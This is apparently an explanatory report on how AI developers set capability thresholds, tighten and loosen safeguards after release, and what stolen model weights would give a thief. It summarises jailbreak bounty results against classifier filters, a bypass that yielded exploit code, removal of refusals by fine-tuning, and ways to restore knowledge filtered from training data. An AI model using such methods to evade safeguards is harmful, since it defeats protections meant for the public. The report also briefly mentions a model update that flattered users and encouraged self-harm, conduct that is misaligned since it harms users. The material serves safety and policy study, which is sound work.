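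The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR compared defines two levels of danger. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it requires both during development. Early security matters because a thief can take the weights before the model is released.

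Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done to reduce that risk. The company thus bases these levels on what a model could do without protections, which is also what matters for a stolen copy.

A Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it define measurable levels for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they can always measure how far the model is from a higher level.

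California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must describe how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose those thresholds themselves, so one company may keep a wider margin than another. But the duty to comply gives outsiders a firmer basis for holding a developer to its framework than a voluntary promise would. One of the complaints about Anthropic's wording in 2024 was that it lacked this firmness.

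### How wide a margin should be

The case for a wide margin is that testers cannot use methods that do not exist yet. Even today's methods can miss a lot. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations of a task. The model may do better with strategies that no person would use, and training it to imitate people will not reveal them. Fine-tuning may also need more examples than the testers have.

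METR's 2024 evaluation protocol recommends very cautious thresholds partly because pausing to investigate when a model reaches one is much less harmful than discovering too late that the model was dangerous. How much later improvement a developer should allow for depends on its plans for the model. If it wants to publish the weights, for example, it has to consider all the fine-tuning that other people might do.

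But wide margins also flag safe models. In the invented example, a developer with an 18-point margin must treat every model above 32% as potentially dangerous, including one that would never get past 40%. The developer may delay a useful product, pay for unneeded protections or turn away legitimate customers.

METR says a developer whose model reaches a cautious threshold should often design better tests before taking expensive measures against a risk that may not exist. But the developer would then be designing those tests just when it most wants the model to pass, so METR wants independent experts, and the public where possible, to examine them.

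Developers should improve elicitation before they widen their margins, because most of the large gains in retests of released models came from capability that the first test missed. A margin wide enough to cover such mistakes would restrict many models that need no restriction. Once the test is good, the margin has to cover only gains from later methods and cheaper computation, which appear to be smaller on the limited evidence so far.

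A safety margin no longer helps once a model's measured capability has reached the level considered dangerous. In 2024 METR considered a model unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe if it could handle only tasks that take a person less than an hour. The UK AI Security Institute now estimates that the strongest models reliably complete cybersecurity tasks of several hours, so a one-hour limit no longer rules out much risk from them. Developers of such models have to argue instead that their safeguards and security are good enough.

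### Theft in Anthropic's recommendations

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the first threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model present a strong case that it does not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the company's products or steal the weights.

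The recommendations cover stronger attackers at higher thresholds. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, the argument should also cover well-resourced groups. Anthropic expects this to require security close to the fourth level RAND defined for protecting weights. For models that could automate AI research, the argument should cover even groups backed by leading states.

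These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not. It expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons continuously, but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic has also argued that theft is a lesser concern at that first threshold. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders it had to protect the weights from. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. That is plausible if a thief keeps the weights private. But a thief who published them would also give many people access, and the developer could not fix this with an update, as it might fix a jailbreak.

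The recommendations do not specify how far ahead a developer should look in its argument about theft, and version 3.4 has no equivalent of the headroom Anthropic left in 2024 for a model stolen in the months after testing. A developer that bases its argument on the model's limited capability has to predict how much elicitation will improve over the period when a stolen copy remains useful. A developer that relies on its own security can avoid that forecast, but its argument fails once someone steals the weights.

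## How safeguards are tightened after release

The second premise of the argument about theft is that developers tighten the safeguards on the served model in response to better elicitation. They can usually do this without changing the weights, but in most of the published cases from 2025 and 2026, they did not tighten safeguards because elicitation had improved.

### One request through a served model

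A programmer who maintains a small theatre's ticketing website might ask an AI model to find security holes in its code so that she can repair them. Someone planning to steal the customers' card details could send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same request to explain why it is hard to tell defence from attack. Companies arrange their safeguards differently, and the layers described here mostly follow those of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026.

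The developer's servers first check the account that sent the request. The developer may have closed the account, or cleared its owner for work that is blocked for everyone else. It can close or clear an account immediately, but it can only check what it has asked customers to prove. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Account checks also take honest users' time and reduce their privacy, and some of these users don't qualify for wider access.

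Account holders also agree to rules of use, which change more slowly. Anthropic revises its rules about once a year, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gave customers five weeks' notice of the latest version.

Next, the request goes to a classifier, a smaller AI model that scores text to sort it as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The programmer's request would probably have triggered the cybersecurity classifier, because Anthropic treated searches for security holes as ambiguous and blocked them.

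A developer can quickly change the score at which a classifier blocks a request, but training it to make a new distinction takes longer. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier in less than three weeks, under pressure from the government's order. A more careful revision of its biology classifier took several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the rules on what to block, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests.

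The main cost to legitimate users is false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. (The company calls this buffer a safety margin, but it has nothing to do with the safety margin in capability tests.)

A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may still refuse because of its training. Refusals are the slowest layer to change because the developer has to train the model further, check that it has not become worse at other things, and replace the copy on the developer's servers.

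Developers can steer a model more quickly through standing instructions that a product places before the user's text. In October 2026 Anthropic added two sentences to the instructions for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, to stop the model from recreating other people's video games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) reports that users complained of refusals to work on their own games. A former writer for the site also found that Claude Code stopped helping him check his own software at the end of October. He suspected another new rule, but Anthropic had confirmed only the one about games.

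A classifier also scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The developer can adjust this filter the same way as the one for requests. A false alarm here is more annoying because the user may lose a half-written answer.

A developer can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Fable 5's system does this and notifies the user, and it originally used Claude Opus 4.8 as the weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, with high-risk requests going to the older GPT-5.2. The programmer would still get help with her website, though the weaker model might miss some of the security holes. A developer can switch to a better substitute when it has one, and by August Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

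Users can judge the drawbacks of a restriction only if they know about it. One day after Fable 5's launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage".

With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require business customers to let it keep all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days. More powerful classifiers can search the stored conversations for signs of misuse, as Anthropic describes in its plan for guarding against help with weapons. This can reveal patterns that no single request shows. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives the example of a stolen company login, whose requests look ordinary one at a time.

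A developer can change what it searches for at any time and apply the new search to conversations it has already stored. This reduces users' privacy, which matters especially to firms that handle legal or medical secrets. Anthropic responded to their complaints by moving the records into storage that the customer controls, as its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains. Automated monitoring continues, but Anthropic's employees no longer review the conversations.

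### What classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic calls its main filters Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains each one on examples it generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this method makes the safeguards easier to update when a new threat appears, because the developer can revise the rules and generate new examples.

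The system described in that paper used one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic included real-time classifiers in a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, aimed mainly at preventing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company prepared these measures before any model required them and first used them with Claude Opus 4.

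*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then made the filters harder to get past and reduced the computation they need. Anthropic started from a later version with separate classifiers for requests and replies. Some harmful replies look innocent when read without the request, so it replaced the request classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the reply together with the request. This worked better but needed 50% more computation.

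To reduce computation, they first ran all the traffic through a classifier that needed less of it. This classifier sent only the suspicious part, about 10%, to the more demanding one. Finally, they replaced the first classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. For a typical open-weight model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

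In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

To test each version, Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, which here had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of these kinds. The researchers counted a bypass as serious if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table compares the versions:

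| System | Computation (earlier version = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

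The saving in computation is the best supported of these results. If the earlier version increased the computation needed to run the model by about 23%, as the January 2025 system did, the final version would increase it by less than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few bypasses. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious bypasses. If attempts are independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the company changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

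Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute classifier in front, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The results suggest that the filters make bypasses rare and hard to find but do not rule them out.

Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two techniques of the kind that had defeated the earlier classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers might find techniques that reduce the model's ability less.

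A refusal rate of 0.05% means the final system would refuse one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests are harmful, so it refuses an even smaller share of harmless requests. But harmful requests are so rare that most refusals may affect legitimate users. If 10 in every million requests were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 490 of its 500 refusals would be mistakes.

Fable 5's filters cover other subjects besides weapons, and at launch they intervened in just under 5% of sessions. A 0.05% block rate per request can produce a rate that high per session, because a session can contain many requests. If each of 100 requests had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block would be 1 − 0.9995^100, or 4.9%. In practice, blocks tend to affect the same people repeatedly, such as security researchers and biologists, so an average understates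 how much blocks affect them and overstates the effect on most other users.

With the broader filters, Fable 5 resisted testers well. An external programme that paid people to find bypasses produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

### What prompted developers to tighten safeguards

If better elicitation led developers to tighten safeguards, some announcements should describe an existing model that people had learned to use more effectively, followed by stricter protections for that model. The table lists the main documented cases:

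| Date | Change | Trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 | New model | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology and adds the matching safeguards | New model with new tools | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports better classifiers and detection after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Incident | Anthropic |
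| January 2026 | Anthropic reports on rebuilt weapons classifiers | Jailbreaks found in testing, and the cost of the old system | Cunningham and colleagues |
| February 2026 | OpenAI adds cybersecurity monitors and vetted access with GPT-5.3-Codex | New model | OpenAI |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with broad filters and 30-day records | New model | Anthropic |
| June 12, 2026 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5, then adds a classifier before restoring it | Jailbreak report, followed by a government order | Anthropic |
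| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and limits access to its full abilities | New model | OpenAI |
| October 8, 2026 | Anthropic clarifies and extends its rules of use | New abilities and new patterns of misuse | Anthropic |
| October 30, 2026 | Anthropic confirms a rule against copying games in Claude Code | Concern about copyright | Tom's Hardware |

None of these ten clearly fits the premise. Half came with a new model. Two come close because tools or scaffolds played a large part in them.

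ChatGPT agent combined the abilities of two earlier OpenAI products, one that operated a web browser and one that researched and wrote reports. In the system card, the report it published with the launch, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Tools and training in how to use them had changed how OpenAI classified its system. But OpenAI had done that training itself and was releasing a new product, rather than reclassifying an older model because outsiders had found better tools for it.

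In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group had built a scaffold that let the model do 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate. The scaffold drew more capability out of an existing model, and Anthropic responded by closing accounts and improving its classifiers. But Anthropic acted because it had discovered an attack, and it probably would have changed nothing if the group had built the same scaffold and never used it.

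Anthropic's new usage rules also have more than one cause. The company says Claude has taken on longer and more independent work over the past year, which could reflect better scaffolds as well as better models. But Anthropic released several models in that time, and it describes most of the rule changes as clarifications of existing rules.

Company policies help explain why most models on the list are new. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High rating to be in place before release, so the decision usually comes at launch. Fortune (2026) reported that this happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI released several more models between GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a new model often launches before anyone has spent long improving how the last one is used. At Anthropic, a better scaffold for an old model does not by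 itself trigger a separate risk analysis.

The public record of safeguard changes may be incomplete. Developers announce major safeguards at launches and after incidents, but they have little reason to publish a small change to a classifier's threshold. Some may tighten their filters without announcing it when they notice users getting more capability out of a model.

The argument about theft doesn't depend on this link, only on developers adding safeguards after the theft for some reason. But the reason affects when they add safeguards and to which models. Safeguards tend to improve sharply when a new model is released, and older models may not receive the same protection. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, one outside tester found its cybersecurity safeguards more robust than those of Opus 4.8, which remained on sale and answered the requests that Fable 5 blocked.

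### Why Fable 5 went offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, a US government order placed both under export controls, which directly caused Anthropic to suspend them for all users.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It says several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

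If that is right, the bypass revealed a gap in the filters rather than a new ability in the model, so it was a fairly minor jailbreak and not an example of improved elicitation. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Sobhan (2026) confirms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had cited national security, and adds that it also asked OpenAI to limit the new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

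The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after legitimate users had been without it for almost three weeks. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during coding and debugging.

### When safeguards become looser

Developers also loosen safeguards after release. Shortly before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that safeguards good enough for a general release did not exist yet, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. It then released Fable 5 with strong but imprecise filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. The company said this approach would let it release the model sooner and narrow the filters later.

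The first large correction, on August 7, was a retrained classifier. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped students, health professionals, and people with everyday questions about their symptoms or lab results. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked.

Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes changes in response to complaints about price, stored data and safeguards. In November, Anthropic announced a further upgrade in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

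If Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, the two reductions together leave about 9% of the blocks at launch (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09). This estimate is rough because the two tests covered different models and may have measured blocks differently.

A more accurate classifier can block fewer questions without weakening protection, because it lets harmless questions through and still stops dangerous ones. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, but the falling number of blocks cannot confirm this, since a more lenient filter would also block fewer questions.

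Vetted-access programmes loosen safeguards only for selected customers. OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity. Approved customers still may not use the models to create malware, steal data or carry out destructive tests.

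Anthropic mostly changes the safeguards around a model instead of training a separate one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to it (Anthropic, 2026). The company also offers approved defenders reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

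Comparing the two versions gives some idea of how much the filters hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such differences to Fable's safeguards. The filters are a much greater hindrance to people whose whole job falls within a blocked subject, and vetted access exists mainly for them.

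Because of these programmes, a served model can have several levels of protection at once. The theatre's programmer might get help with her website only from the weaker model, while an approved security firm gets help from the stronger one. Someone could also steal the login to an approved account. Access to Mythos models normally comes with 30 days of stored records, which could help Anthropic notice when someone else is using an approved customer's account.

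## What a stolen copy gains, lacks and keeps

Later safeguards almost certainly won't apply to a stolen copy, because developers run most of them on their own servers. How much the copy gains from later elicitation methods depends on how much of a good set-up is public and what the thief can add. A developer can limit the damage in advance by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights, although it is unclear how long this would keep working in a leading model.

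### What anyone can download

A published prompting method is only text, so a thief can use it on the day it appears. Much of the software used with a model is also free. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the scaffolds that Hu and colleagues compared, are open source, and OpenAI has published the code for the command-line version of Codex. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to databases, browsers and other tools. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang spread a large model across several chips and let it handle many requests at once.

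Public scaffolds often work well with models they weren't designed for, at least in programming. On the *SWE-Serve* tasks, for example, leading models scored at least as high in mini-SWE-agent as in their makers' own scaffolds. A thief would therefore lose little without the developer's scaffold for this kind of work.

The choice of scaffold matters more on other tasks. When agents had to fine-tune other models, they nearly always did better with their makers' scaffolds than with OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings. A thief with an unsuitable scaffold could miss most of a model's ability without realizing it. However, OpenAI published an explanation of both settings, which a thief could use.

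A thief can also train the weights further without anyone's permission, whereas METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service. Further training can be cheap for a small model. The experiment by Wei and colleagues used less than $36 of computing. A leading model needs far more chips because it is so much larger.

### What the thief has to supply

Weights are useless without a program that runs them, and writing that program requires knowledge of the architecture. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online forum discussion, one participant guessed that writing it without that knowledge could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. That range is too wide to be of much use. The participant also said that getting Google's open-weight Gemma model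 to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even starting from a published description and a working but faulty version. An obvious objection, also raised in the discussion, is that anyone who can copy the weights can very likely copy some of the code. These are informal opinions, but they fit RAND's judgement that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights.

A recent model also works best in the set-up its developer trained it for, which includes a specific format for requesting tools and, in some cases, a specific way of condensing its own history. Public documentation describes part of this set-up, but the developer's servers convert customers' requests into the exact form used in training. A thief without the conversion program would have to reconstruct that form, and mistakes could make a capable model perform poorly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to work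 from summaries of its own history, would probably lose more performance from a mismatch than an older model without such training.

Some products, such as ChatGPT, combine several models. Someone who stole only the main model would have to replace the others with open-weight models, or use the developer's versions as an ordinary customer with the usual safeguards.

Chips are a more obvious shortage. RAND estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the newer B300 has 288. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 H100s (2,000 / 80) or 7 B300s (2,000 / 288 ≈ 6.9) to hold its weights, plus more memory for the text it is processing.

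That is enough to run the model, but working through a large token budget would take a long time. If one such set of chips handles 1,000 tokens a second, an attempt with 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's tests on simulated networks, would take about 28 hours. Ten attempts would take almost 12 days on one set of chips, but only 28 hours on ten sets. The real speed depends on the model and the software, but at any speed, more chips would finish a set of attempts sooner.

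Running and retraining a model of this size also takes engineers who have done similar work. A shortage of such engineers matters less as AI agents improve, since agents can already fine-tune other models and write useful scaffolds for weaker ones. A thief who gets the stolen model running could also use it for some of the remaining engineering.

### States and criminal groups

A state and a small criminal group would have the same access to public methods, but they differ in nearly everything else. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

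| What the thief needs | A state | A small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods and software | Full access | Full access |
| Architecture and code | Can assign engineers to fill any gaps | Depends mostly on what it managed to copy |
| Developer's scaffold and training details | Can rebuild much of this by experiment | Would mostly use public substitutes |
| Chips | Often has data centres, though export controls limit some states | Could rent a few servers, but the provider might notice |
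| Skilled staff | Can recruit them | Has few and would lean on AI agents |
| Specialised material for retraining | May have its own laboratories and experts | Would struggle to obtain it |

A criminal group may not need better elicitation, because fraud and simple hacking often require only ordinary abilities. For such a group, the main attraction of a stolen copy would be that nobody blocks requests or closes accounts. Better elicitation matters more to a state that wants to attack well-defended networks or speed up its own research.

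The companies' safety policies give some idea of which thieves are likely to succeed. Microsoft's policy, quoted in METR's December 2025 comparison, requires high-risk models to be secured against most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI claims enough protection to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, aims to make theft extremely difficult, first for such attackers and eventually for states. Google DeepMind recommends the fourth of its security levels only for models that could automate its AI research, and says the whole field would have to adopt that level.

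If companies achieve the security they plan, small criminal groups will rarely steal a leading model, and most successful thieves will be states, so it would be a mistake to assume that a thief lacks chips or staff. But an insider could sell or publish the weights, or a state could pass them on, and either could give a small group a model it could never have stolen itself.

### What stays with the developer

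A stolen copy comes without account checks, classifiers or stored conversations, and the developer can't see what its holder does with it. METR notes in its comparison that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

Some companies acknowledge that their safeguards assume the model has not been stolen. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, defines four levels of safeguards for deployed models, the highest of which should withstand bypass attempts by state-supported attackers. But G42 sets all four levels "presuming that our development environment's information security has not been violated", so even the highest does not cover a stolen copy. Magic describes the effectiveness of its safeguards as "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". Those safeguards include training the model to refuse as well as monitoring its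 output, so Magic does not rely on trained refusals after a theft, even though a thief would copy them along with the weights.

Published weights raise the same problem. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026) point out that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off external safeguards, and that a developer cannot reliably recall existing copies. They contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights.

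The paper covers models that companies release on purpose, and a stolen model may be less well protected against modification. The developer of an open-weight model knows that strangers will modify it and can build protections into the weights. A company that keeps its weights private has less reason to do so. The European Code of Practice mostly treats theft as a matter of security. It calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, but lets companies take into account how they distribute the model.

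A thief also misses every later version of the model. Someone who took Fable 5's weights at launch would not get Fable 5.2, and the stolen model would improve only if the thief trained it further. A prompt that gets past the model's trained refusals on the day of the theft will keep working on the stolen copy, even if the developer retrains the served model to resist it.

### What remains in the weights

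The thief has everything that the model learned before the theft, including its refusals, but further training can remove those.

The copy may also be more capable than the product most customers know. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a thief who stole the weights of one would have both. Anthropic vets Mythos customers, but this only controls who gets an account and doesn't protect the weights from theft.

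More lasting protection has to come from filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), a group mainly from the AI research organisation EleutherAI and AISI, tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They worked with a fairly harmless substitute, a public set of exam questions about biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

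The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and approved the document if it found too few of them. More than 90% of the documents passed. A classifier then judged the rest by their meaning and removed those it rated hazardous. This took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

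Such a filter has to remove a lot of harmless text to miss very little hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* at a setting that catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Those trained on filtered data did about as well on general knowledge as a model trained on unfiltered data. On the biology questions, they scored no better than chance when rating each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when given all the options together, which may partly reflect skill at guessing.

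O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had added protections only after training. The researchers acknowledge that this is still not much training. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand.

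They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computation. The documents and exam questions they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to produce, and material about real weapons would require rarer expertise. The type of thief matters most here, because a criminal group could rent the chips but might never assemble the text, while a state with a weapons programme might already have it. The state's experts would also need a model's help less.

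Teaching the models false information did not strengthen the protection. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The models may have learned enough about the style of the subject from the false papers to guess better.

### When the knowledge comes back through the prompt

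Filtering leaves a model's general ability to read and reason intact, so the model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with Claude's help, each based on the summary of a biology paper. Without the summary, the questions were hard for anyone but an expert. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did.

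A search tool does the same thing automatically, as it did with the timetable in the ferry example. A thief can use public software to connect a filtered model to a search engine or a private collection of documents.

How much this weakens the protection depends on how easily the thief can find the dangerous information. If it is easy to find online, the thief could read it without a model, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little. They may be underestimating strong models, because a model that can combine twenty papers and correct a plan does more than a search engine. Filtering protects better when the information is secret or scattered, since the thief has to find it first.

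The researchers also tried *circuit breaking*, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. After this training, the filtered models failed the new questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of protections withstood further training and the summaries together, and a capable thief could use both.

A developer serving a model can benefit from its ability to use information supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. This would suit the vetted-access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also help against theft, because the database could stay on the developer's servers even if someone copied the weights.

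### How much retraining restores the knowledge

Later studies removed knowledge in other ways and measured how quickly it returned. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either replaced them with a placeholder or left them visible without training the model to predict them.

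With the placeholder method, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures describe the model before any retraining, and a thief doesn't have to repeat all the missing computation. The researchers needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge after the placeholder method as after RMU, an *unlearning* method that tries to erase knowledge after training. After document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

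Shilov and colleagues let the model learn biology, the unwanted subject, but confined that knowledge to a small part of the network. During training, examples labelled as biology could change only that part, which the researchers deleted at the end. What the model learned from unlabelled biology examples tended to end up there too, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. However, the full model exists until the deletion, and a developer that kept it for approved customers would give thieves a more capable model to steal.

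In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. In their smallest model, with 113 million weights, this tripled the retraining needed to restore the lost performance. In their largest, with about a billion weights, it increased the retraining needed 20-fold and did little harm to general performance.

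Filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and filtering with suppression lasted for 2.09 million. Glarou and Jaggi call both amounts small, and the larger is 0.010% of the text in the model's original training.

The studies give very different impressions of how long filtering lasts:

| Study | Weights in the model | Filtered subject | Test of recovery | Retraining after filtering alone |
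|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology with dangerous uses | Exam questions | Strong resistance through about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Predicting biology text | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical research text | 0.10 million tokens |

The choice of test probably explains much of the difference. The models in *DETER* learned from educational web pages, but the test used research articles. A model can get better at predicting such articles by picking up their style, before it has learned many of the medical facts needed to answer exam questions. The filters also left different amounts of related text in the training data.

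*TamperBench* (2026) is a set of tests that covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. It responds to what it describes as a crisis of "reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which studies differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

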